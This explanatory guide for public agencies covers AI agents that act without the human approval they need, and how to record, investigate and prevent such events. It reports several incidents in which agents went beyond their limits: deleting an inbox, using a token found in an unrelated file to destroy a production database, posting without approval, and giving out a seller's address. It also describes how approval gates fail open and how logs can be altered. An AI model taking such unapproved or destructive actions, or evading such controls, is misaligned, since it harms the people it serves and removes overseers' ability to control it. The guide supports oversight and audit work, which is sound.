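# When an AI system in a public agency acts without the required human approval: how to record, escalate and investigate it

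## What an approval gate is and what counts as acting without approval

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out steps itself, such as updating a record or sending a letter. Most current agents rely on a large language model to choose the steps, and they act through the databases, mail systems and payment systems their operators have connected to them. An agent with access to a mail system can both draft a letter and send it, whereas a chatbot can only draft it for a person to send. Public agencies have begun to use agents, often on the condition that a person approves certain actions first.

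An approval gate is a point in a process where an action must wait until an authorised person approves it. An action that required approval but ran without a valid one is an unapproved execution, even if it was the right action and did no harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes unauthorised actions from erroneous ones. An agent that books an appointment on the wrong date has taken an erroneous action, while an agent that skips an approval required by an instruction, a policy or a standard procedure has taken an unauthorised one. An action can be erroneous even if it was approved.

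Suppose a benefits office pays a monthly housing allowance. Its AI agent compares the wages that employers report with the income that claimants declared. When the two differ, the agent prepares a suspension request that names the claimant, the payment to stop, the start date and the reason, with a draft letter attached. A caseworker reads the request and approves, changes or rejects it. The agent may instruct the payment system to stop the money only after an approval. By law, the office "may" suspend a payment when income passes a limit, and the head of the office has delegated that power to caseworkers above a certain grade. Under the office's rules, an approval lapses after five working days, or sooner if the claimant's file changes. The head of payments is the system owner, the named official who answers for an AI system's actions.

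### Where the gate sits

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, describes four levels of autonomy and illustrates them with the scheduling of a meeting. At level 1, the software suggests times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. No gate is necessary because the person carries out the action. At level 2, the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation, and the gate is the person's approval before it is sent. At level 3, the system receives a general instruction to set up a meeting with three colleagues next week, books it under permissions it already holds, logs what it did and notifies the user. The human decision is made when the permissions are granted, and there is no gate before the individual booking. At level 4, the system watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits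 and refers exceptions to a person, so a gate can remain only for the exceptions.

These levels fit single actions better than whole systems. The agent in the benefits office reads wage records at level 3, since nobody approves each lookup, and suspends payments at level 2. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, set the approval rules for its IT support agent by type of ticket. Dayos scored each type on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible the action was and how feasible human review was. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, then waits for an engineer to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

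An approval gate can be a technical block or just an instruction to the agent to ask first. IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. Although the type of gate greatly affects how often it fails, the definition is the same for both types. If the office required approval and the action ran without it, the event is an unapproved execution.

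### Which actions must wait

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States said in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that a system's designers or operators determine when an action needs human approval, and that they should not delegate this decision to the agent. This is presumably because an agent that wrongly classifies a case as trivial would, for the same reason, fail to request approval.

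The six agencies want operators to block high-impact actions until a person approves them. They recommend checkpoints for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. For everything else they recommend a risk assessment that sorts actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

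The Government of Canada asks for a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action alters a system's state, by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. An action is exempt only if its expected impact is "demonstrably low" and it is "trivially reversible". Suppose an agent changes a claimant's telephone number. An office that followed the six agencies might well decide that an error here would be minor and allow the change without approval. Under the Canadian rule, the office would first have to show that the impact is low, which is harder if it uses that number to warn people about suspensions.

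Suspending a payment needs an approval gate under either approach. One accounting entry can reverse the suspension, but it can't undo the harm to a claimant who has missed her rent in the meantime, or recall the letter that has already gone out. IMDA lists sent communications as an example of irreversible actions, for which it recommends human approval.

The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the benefits office should not involve its agent in suspensions at all, even with an approval gate. The Government of Canada is less restrictive, though it too prefers narrow internal workflows in which public servants authorise the consequential actions. An office that uses an agent for suspensions anyway is relying mainly on the gate to justify that decision.

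Not all official guidance insists on prior approval. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which extends the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, requires either a human in the loop or a human "on the loop", where systems run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. If an agency has chosen the second arrangement for an action, that action needs no prior approval and cannot be an unapproved execution, even if it turns out badly. Where approvals do apply, the addendum recommends building the constraints into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass them. Agencies therefore need a written list of gated actions. Without one, people will argue after the event about whether an action needed approval, and the team that runs the agent will have an obvious interest in saying it did not.

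### When an approval is valid

Five conditions, drawn from several pieces of guidance, settle whether an approval was valid:

1. Right person. The approver held the authority to take this decision at the time.
2. This action. The approval covers the action that ran, for the person or record it affected.
3. This content. The amount, date, grounds and other particulars match what the approver saw.
4. Before execution. The approval came first.
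5. Still in force. It had not lapsed, nobody had withdrawn it, and the facts it rested on had not materially changed.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once at start-up and then act on an outdated "allow" decision. Products differ widely in how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA presents as a case study, an approval to edit files lasts for one session, while an approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. Either setting may be reasonable for software work, but a permanent approval would make little sense in the benefits office, because the claimant's circumstances can change within the week.

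An approval can cover more than one action, provided its limits are explicit. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in the same collection of cases, runs its payroll through an agent. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Any action within those limits is approved. This method suits payroll because rules determine the amounts. It is much less suitable for suspensions, because a caseworker who approves two hundred of them together has probably not considered whether to suspend each person.

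With the five conditions in hand, the events that a governance team is likely to meet can be sorted.

**No approval.** In the simplest case of unapproved execution, the payment stops although no caseworker acted on the request. This category also includes approval by a colleague without the delegated power, which fails the first condition, and ungated actions that produce a gated result. In an example from the Government of Canada, a service agent meant only to draft replies begins closing tickets because certain reply actions in the ticketing system mark a ticket as resolved. Similarly, if setting a claim to "under review" also halts the payment, an office that gates only the "suspend" command leaves a way to suspend payments without approval.

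**Retrospective approval** is approval given after the action has run. It doesn't change the fact that the gate failed, so the event remains an unapproved execution. For example, a system stops a payment at nine, and at eleven a caseworker looks at the file, agrees and clicks "approve". By then she is deciding whether to undo the stop rather than whether to allow it, with the letter already sent and a colleague perhaps waiting for the matter to be dropped. Whether her later decision can repair the legal position is a question for the agency's lawyers.

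**The approval was for something different.** The caseworker approves a suspension from November and the agent applies it from October, or she approves it for one tenant and the agent also stops the allowance of the tenant's brother at the same address. This is also an unapproved execution, and it is hard to find because there is an approval with the right case number. CodeBuddy has a safeguard against a version of this problem. If a developer has given standing permission for a command that fetches documentation, and a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, the software can require new approval.

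**Approval without real review.** The caseworker approves the request four seconds after it appears, without opening the wage record. All five conditions are formally met, so this is a weak approval rather than an unapproved execution.

One could reasonably object to that last classification on the grounds that an approval without review is not an approval. The law sometimes comes close to this position. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), in the law-enforcement part of the UK's Data Protection Act as amended from February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses the wider data protection rules in a draft of March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft calls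 for a reviewer who has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can override it, and rubber-stamping is not enough. A decision with only a weak approval may therefore legally count as solely automated.

It is still better to count weak approvals separately from unapproved executions. A team can check records to see whether an approval existed, who gave it and what it covered, but it has to judge whether the approver was paying attention, mostly from statistical evidence. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who seldom reject or modify an agent's actions and for very short response times, but reviewers will also reject few actions when the agent is usually right. If the team counted weak approvals as unapproved executions, its total would vary with its opinion of its caseworkers. The remedies also differ, because blocking the payment system until someone clicks "approve" doesn't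 make a caseworker who always clicks review more carefully. Weak approvals still matter. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and a team that finds a pattern of four-second approvals should record and pursue it as a separate problem.

### Why public agencies are different

When an agent skips a required approval, a private firm has broken its own rules and perhaps a contract, but a public agency may have done something it had no power to do. Legislation commonly gives a power to an office-holder, who delegates it to officials in particular positions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, treats authority to act as fundamental to administrative decisions and recommends audit functions that can report decisions against delegations.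 The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance from Australia's federal drafting office, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself. If the benefits office operates under a similar rule, has no such provision, and its agent stops a payment without approval, then no caseworker has made a decision and the agent had no power to make one, so it is unclear who, if anyone, suspended the payment in law.

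A decision can be unlawful even when its outcome is correct, so a team that checks only the outcome will clear events that a court might not. Suppose a system suspends payments to a claimant whose income really was over the limit. The figures are right, and any caseworker would probably have approved the suspension. But the statute provides that the office "may" suspend, so somebody with that power had to consider whether it should, given circumstances such as an illness or a pending correction from the employer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that automating such discretion risks an invalid exercise of power. The courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to get independent legal advice before they automate any. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* records that in August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman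 reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the jobseeker's circumstances.

Claimants also cannot switch to another benefits office. A bank that froze accounts without cause would notice customers leaving, but a benefits office would not get that warning. Some claimants also find it hard to object. The Ombudsman asks agencies to give special support to people with disability, older people and those in remote areas, and to explain clearly when failing to engage with an automated system could lead to an adverse decision. A claimant who struggles with the online form may also struggle to contest a suspension, or may assume that the suspension is correct. The office therefore cannot treat an absence of complaints as evidence that its approval gate worked.

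## How actions come to run without approval

An AI system's action can run without the required approval for at least seven reasons, and several can apply to one incident. The cause determines where a team should look for traces and which repair will work. Two records matter in every case. The approval record shows who approved what, when and on what information. The system that the AI acts on, such as a payment system, makes the execution record, which shows what that system did, when and for which identity. Most documented incidents come from companies, but their AI agents use databases and access rights much as a benefits office's agent would.

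### The gate was only an instruction

A benefits office might write "wait for a caseworker before suspending a payment" into its agent's instructions, while its payment system accepts suspensions from the agent with or without approval. The agent usually waits, but it may suspend a payment without approval when it is working through a very long file or when suspension looks like the obvious next step.

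In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It continued until she switched off her computer, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from a British accountancy body. The same set-up had worked on a dummy inbox. Yue explained that the real inbox was too big and the agent lost the instruction. That is plausible, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and agents often condense the earlier part of a long session to make room. A test on ten short files would not reveal the fault. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its ChatGPT Agent would not always ask for confirmation where it should, as NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* reported.

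After such a failure, the execution record shows the agent's usual identity, and there is no approval record and often no approval request. If the office keeps the full text that the model received, it can check whether the instruction was still there. People easily mistake this failure for carelessness by the user (Yue called hers a "rookie mistake") or disobedience by the model, and may then overlook that nothing outside the model was blocking the action.

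An incident at Meta in March 2026 may belong here too. The Information reported that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours engineers could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the event Sev 1, which The Decoder describes as its second-highest level. The company confirmed the incident, said that nobody had mishandled user data, and noted that the post was labelled as AI-generated. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report cited other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach. It is unclear whether a technical block failed, the agent ignored an instruction,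 or the engineer had only assumed the agent would ask before posting.

The agent's only unapproved action was to post a message, and a person took the steps that followed. In the benefits office, an agent could similarly file an unreviewed note saying a claimant's income is over the limit, and a caseworker who trusts the note could then approve a suspension. The suspension would have an approval record, so a team that checks only suspensions would miss the unapproved note behind it.

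### The agent's credentials were broader than the gate assumed

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. If the office builds its gate into the caseworkers' screen but the agent holds a credential that works directly on the payment system, the agent can suspend a payment without the request reaching the gate.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.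 It found the token it needed in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

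PocketOS also had an instruction. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, including a ban on destructive commands unless the user explicitly requests them. But that rule concerned commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it is debatable whether it covered storage volumes. The explanation is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question.

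Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main points of Crane's. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make it obvious which kind to pick.

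This type of failure leaves a normal-looking execution record with a valid credential, perhaps one issued for another purpose, but no entry in the gate's log. An investigator may mistake the action for routine work by the credential's owner, or for an intrusion using a stolen credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with excessive access to financial systems, through which an attacker changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under the trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

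Amazon blames excessive access for a disruption in December 2025 involving Kiro, its own coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent chose to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working in. The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the event affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It said the cause was user error, namely a misconfigured role (a set of access rights that was set up wrongly). Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event.

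### An old permission was reused

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's consumer agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, but he assumed the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse accepted a buyer's offer and gave out the address. Within a day, the buyer was outside Robb's house late at night, and Muse sent a message saying Robb was there when he was not. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

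Whether Muse acted without approval depends on what "always allow" covered, and Robb and Meta understood it differently. A public agency has less excuse for this ambiguity because it can write down what each permission covers and when it ends. In the benefits office, a caseworker approves a suspension on Monday, and the employer corrects the wage record on Wednesday. On Thursday, the agent retries a command that had failed, relying on Monday's approval. Under the office's rules, that approval lapsed when the file changed, but the software did not check whether it was still valid.

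An old or already used approval can make an action look properly approved, because the record shows the right claimant and a real caseworker's name. The signs are an approval older than the last change to the file, or several executions that point to one approval meant for a single action. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about outdated "allow" decisions, which cause the same problem for whole systems. In its example, an attacker who has compromised one component of a customer support agent can use account functions that should require a fresh check for every request.

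### A permitted action triggered a gated one

In the Government of Canada's example, a service agent that is only supposed to draft replies fails in this way, because its reply actions also close tickets. It starts closing them during a surge in demand, some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

The agent's own log may contain only permitted actions. The ticketing system records the closure, but possibly under the name of an automatic rule, in which case a search for closures by the agent will find none. On a dashboard, the failure might even look like success, since tickets are closing faster just when demand is high. A manager could also attribute the closures to staff rushing through the backlog.

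In the guide's better version, the team has restricted the agent to a short list of actions and set it to pause and alert staff if it attempts or triggers anything resembling a closure. Staff also have a stop button and a tested procedure for reopening tickets. When the surge comes, closures still happen, but the team notices immediately and restores the cases. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such safeguards work. It does show the check placed on the change in the ticket's status, where it catches a closure whichever action caused it. The benefits office could do the same by requiring approval for every change that stops payments, including a claim's move to "under review".

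### The gate failed open

An approval gate that breaks can fail open, letting the action through, or fail closed, stopping it. Suppose the payment system checks with a separate approval service whether a caseworker has approved a command to suspend a payment, and waits thirty seconds for a reply. The approval service is down for maintenance. A programmer set the payment system to treat no reply as approval, so the suspension goes ahead.

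The programmer may have had a good reason to let actions proceed when the approval service is down. If the same service also approves outgoing payments, blocking them during an outage could leave thousands of tenants without their rent money. For suspensions, blocking is the safe choice, because an outage should not cut anybody off. A single default for all actions will therefore be wrong for some of them.

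Software can fail open even without an outage. In another post on Railway's engineering, Abdelwahab describes a function that schedules delayed deletions of storage volumes. If certain required information is missing, such as the user's identity, the function deletes the volume immediately. The delay is there to allow time to undo a deletion, not to get approval, but an approval gate with the same logic would let requests through without approval when such information was missing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents, by default, stop and refer uncertain situations to a human reviewer.

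When an outage lets actions run without approval, the records typically show a cluster of executions within a short period, timeouts or errors in the gate's log, and blanks where the approver's name should be. Caseworkers may have approved the requests and the entries been lost, but the blanks alone don't establish this. The team can test that explanation by checking whether the requests ever reached a caseworker's screen. The gate will probably work when tested the next day, but that is little evidence that it worked during the outage.

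### Someone had switched approval off

Approval takes time, and people who have approved several hundred actions without incident start to question the need for it. Information Age cites an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which about 20% of new users let the agent run with full automatic approval, rising to more than 40% as users gained experience. The same article cites a survey by the security company Delinea in which 90% of organisations were pressing their IT staff to relax security controls to accommodate AI agents. Delinea sells such controls, so the figure deserves some caution.

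In the benefits office, a supervisor facing a backlog in December might turn on automatic approval for small suspensions and forget to turn it off in January. If the system logs changes to its settings, the log will contain one entry with the supervisor's name, followed by weeks of suspensions that nobody reviewed. Some systems also record an approval for each suspension under the supervisor's account. These records resemble weak approvals, in which a person clicks without reading, but approvals at three in the morning or at perfectly regular intervals suggest that no person was involved.

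The team must also find out whether the supervisor had the authority to change the setting. If the head of payments had formally removed the approval requirement, the later suspensions did not count as unapproved executions under the office's own rules, though the law might still have required a person to decide.

The Kiro disruption might also fit here. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a Financial Times passage in which an Amazon employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. If both statements are correct, either somebody had changed the default or an engineer had authorised the change without foreseeing the result. In the second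 case, the change was approved, but the approval was poor and the role was too broad.

### The gate was never built, or no longer matched the law

Amanda Williamson, AI director at Deloitte New Zealand, asked a Perplexity agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova, assuming it would ask her to confirm the order. Instead, the NZ Herald reports, it tried to buy them with the card saved in her supermarket account, and failed only because the card had expired. An agency can make the same assumption on a larger scale. For example, a project plan might require human approval for both suspensions and letters, but the developers build the approval step only for suspensions. Everyone who has read the plan then believes that both have one.

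An approval gate can also become obsolete when the law changes. Suppose parliament decides that only a senior officer may suspend the allowance of a household with children. If the software still lets any caseworker approve the suspension after the law takes effect, it will accept approvals from people who no longer have the authority to give them. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess an agent's risks and controls whenever the relevant law or policy changes. The process may also lack a step for a judgement the law requires. Australia's automatic cancellations of income support, for example, took no account of jobseekers' circumstances.

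Of the seven causes, this one leaves the least trace. The records are consistent, because either all the approvals are there or nobody listed the action as needing one, so the process looks normal. To find the failure, someone has to compare the existing approval gates with the current law and delegations. By then, the failure may affect every decision made since the law changed or the agent went into service.

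### AI failure or ordinary access-control failure?

Amazon and Meta both blame people for their incidents. According to Futurism, Meta stressed that its agent made no technical changes itself and said the breach would not have happened had the engineer "known better, or did other checks". Amazon made a similar argument again in March 2026, after the Financial Times described an internal briefing on recent outages of Amazon's shopping site. The briefing mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that only one outage involved an AI tool, that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that the cause was unrelated to AI. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming people rather than the tool, while the Financial Times's account of the December event relies on unnamed employees.

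Still, good evidence supports the access-control reading. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer destroyed a production volume with the same API command (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The customer had meant to delete a different volume and did not mention AI. Railway's staff replied that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website. If Railway had extended the window to API deletions then, the PocketOS deletion would have been reversible even if the agent had behaved the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want organisations to manage AI risks within their existing cyber security frameworks.

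An ordinary script with Crane's token, however, would have kept managing domains, whereas the agent looked for a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume that nobody had mentioned. Information Age reports that when social media users told Crane he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Abdelwahab accepts part of this argument. He writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that after a mistake it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the event as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and cites the agent's autonomous decision as the reason for including it. The six cyber security agencies stress existing frameworks but also concede that governance designed for people does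 not always transfer to agents.

Security practitioners disagree in the same way. In Alger's *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (2026), Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the PocketOS deletion an access-control failure that unconstrained autonomy made possible. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace says access control did not break down and the guardrails were only guidance, which the agent could disregard. Both work for companies that sell security products. Still, both want limits that the model cannot override.

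The label an agency gives the event mainly affects what it does next. An agency that labels it an access-control failure will withdraw the excess rights, look for other accounts with the same rights, including those of staff and scripts, and restart the agent fairly soon. It may never ask why the agent went beyond its task, and if it files the event as user error, the people responsible for AI may not hear of it. An agency that labels it an AI failure will stop the agent, question the vendor and check where else it uses the same model. It may then replace the model but leave the credential in place, where the next model could use it.

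In the PocketOS case, the deletion happened because the agent chose to delete and the token it used allowed it, and removing either cause would have prevented it. An agency should fix access rights first, because it can change them itself within hours and the change also protects against people and scripts. It should record the agent's behaviour separately in the file and follow it up separately, because an agent that searches for credentials in one task may do so in others where nobody has checked the permissions. If the law required a caseworker to decide and none did, the suspension the claimant faces has the same legal defect whether the fault lay in the model or in a misconfigured role.

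## The records that must exist beforehand

Suppose a claimant complains to an ombudsman in March that the benefits office stopped her housing allowance in October and nobody there can say who decided to. To find that the suspension was an unapproved execution, the ombudsman needs evidence that suspensions required approval in October, that the payment system stopped this payment at a certain time, and that no valid approval existed by then. The last point is the hardest to establish, because an approval may be missing from the file either because nobody gave it or because the office often loses records. A missing approval is good evidence only if the office can show that every approval leaves an entry and that nobody can remove an entry without a trace.

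The office cannot create this evidence after the complaint. A caseworker who handles forty requests a day will not remember one from five months earlier. Running the agent again on the same file would not establish what happened, because an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note.

### What the two records contain

For a suspension, the approval record and the execution record need roughly these fields:

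| | Approval record | Execution record |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Request number | The same request number, received with the command |
| Who | The caseworker's own account and the delegation she acted under | The identity and credential that sent the command, and on whose behalf |
| What | Her decision, and the claimant, payment, start date and reason she saw | The claimant, payment and start date applied, with the payment's status before and after |
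| When | Time the request appeared on her screen, and time she decided | Time the command arrived, and time it took effect |
| Basis | Versions of the wage record and draft letter on display | The approval that the payment system checked, if any, and the result |
| Status | Expiry date, and any withdrawal | Success, failure or error |
| Written by | The approval service | The payment system |

The list combines several proposals. The Government of Canada asks departments to log the approvals given and, for each use of a tool, the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of parameters passed. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, sets a higher minimum that also includes the version of the policy in force, the evidence the agent retrieved, the full inputs and outputs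 of each tool, the changes proposed and made, and the results of the checks that let the action through.

The "who" fields need particular care because an agent may work with a user's permissions or with its own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain, including the identity behind each use of a tool and the full chain of delegation. If the benefits office's agent sent its commands through a caseworker's account, the execution record would look as if she had stopped the payment herself. The Government of Canada recommends a distinct ID for each agent, which avoids this.

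The payment's status before and after the command matters because an approval can depend on facts that change. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this with simulated bank transfers. They approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, then let another payment use up the reserve before the agent resumed. With each of the three models they tried, the transfer went ahead in all four cases. A log containing only "approved" and "transferred" would not show that the condition had been broken.

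One entry per action may also not be enough. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes design patterns in which the software writes one entry before an action, another after it and another if the action fails. If the payment system crashes halfway through a suspension, the entry written beforehand still shows that the agent sent the command.

The request number links the two records. The approval service should issue it when the agent submits a request, and any command to the payment system should include it. A claimant number would not work, because a claimant may face two suspensions in a year, and the approval of one would then appear to cover both. Older payment systems may have no field for a request number. The office must then match records by claimant, payment and date, which leaves doubt when two requests are similar.

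Neither record explains which rules applied on the day, so the office also needs a dated history of four things:

- **Model.** The exact version, including updates the vendor made without being asked.
- **Prompt.** The agent's standing instructions, word for word.
- **Permissions.** What each credential could do, and which caseworkers held the delegated power.
- **Configuration.** Which actions had a gate, whether automatic approval was on, and what the payment system did when the approval service failed to answer.

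Each execution record can then cite the version numbers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want every incident report to include the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system and try to reproduce them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also lists the scope of credentials among the things auditors need. The founder of PocketOS did not know the scope of his token.

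### Five kinds of decision

Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass separately. Many systems would record only "approved" or "not approved", which loses information an investigator needs.

If a caseworker changes the start date from October to November before she approves, the payment system's action should match her version rather than the agent's. If she rejects the request, there should be no suspension, and a suspension that happens anyway is more alarming than one nobody reviewed. An override might occur when the software warns her that the claimant's file has just changed and she goes ahead anyway. She may have a good reason, but she should have to enter it.

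An emergency bypass lets actions run without the gate for a limited time, for example to pay rents while the approval service is down. Marking those payments "approved" would create false records, and logging nothing would make them look like unexplained failures, so the office should log who ordered the bypass, why, and when it began and ended. That log entry is not a decision on each case, so the office should not allow a bypass for suspensions, which the law requires a caseworker to decide.

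### Who writes the records

The Government of Canada wants departments to log all of an agent's actions in a system that the agent cannot change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to isolate agents so that the agents have no write access to logs. In their example, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

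An agent can damage a log without malice. For example, an agent assigned to free disk space could delete old entries as clutter. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. The agent can still write notes about its work, which may later help find the cause of a failure, but the office should treat them as the agent's account and keep them separate from the evidence of what happened.

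That evidence should come from the system acted upon, because a workflow's own record of an approval can be wrong. Deng and colleagues tested 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting applications. They ran each workflow twice with the same content, choosing Approve once and Reject once. After Reject, 55 held the action back and four carried it out. Three of those four never checked which answer the person had given. The fourth followed its path for rejected requests but wrote "Approved" in the status field, so an auditor relying on that field would have concluded that the person had approved the request.

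A design review would have found an approval step in all four workflows. The researchers picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and four failures are too few to estimate how often agencies would see this. Still, the finding shows that the approval record should come from the service where the caseworker clicked, not from a later step in the workflow.

An approval record also does not show that the approved action was carried out. In another test, Deng and colleagues paused and resumed tasks in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. CrewAI saved all 672 approvals but never carried out 336 of the approved actions. Investigators can confirm whether an action took place only by checking the system that holds the orders, payments or posts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the boundary an organisation monitors, and recommend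 independent monitoring that checks an agent's reports against system logs.

### Clocks

An approval must come before the execution, so a difference between two clocks can change the finding. Suppose a caseworker approves a suspension at 10:00:00 and the payment system carries it out 40 seconds later. If the payment system's clock is a minute slow, it records the suspension at 09:59:40, and a proper approval looks retrospective. The opposite error is worse because it hides a failure. If the payment system acts at 10:00 and the caseworker approves at 10:02, but the approval service's clock is three minutes slow, the service records the approval at 09:59, before the suspension.

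Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical challenges of reporting agent incidents. The office should set the clocks of the approval service and the payment system from one time source, store times in a single time zone, and log any measured difference between the clocks. It can also depend less on clocks by having the approval service generate a random code at the moment of approval and the payment system store that code when it acts. The stored code then shows that the approval came first.

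### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Even if the agent cannot alter the log, an administrator might, or a manager who wants to hide that an approval was late. Bilal and colleagues argue that accountability collapses after an incident if the integrity of the logs has not been protected, and they recommend tamper-evident logging. A common method is the hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short value, or fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint is computed from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

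A toy version can be checked by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the request number and the time written as a number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Request 416 approved at 08:40 | 31 × 0 + 416 + 840 = 1,256 | 259 |
| Request 417 approved at 11:04 | 31 × 259 + 417 + 1,104 = 9,550 | 577 |
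| Request 418 approved at 11:20 | 31 × 577 + 418 + 1,120 = 19,425 | 482 |

The payment system carried out request 417 at 09:00, before it was approved at 11:04. Suppose someone changes the approval time to 08:50. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint for that entry gets 323, but the log contains 577. If the forger replaces 577 with 323, the next entry's fingerprint comes out as 584 instead of 482. To hide one change, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

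Finding a different text with the same fingerprint would take minutes with the toy function, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make this infeasible.

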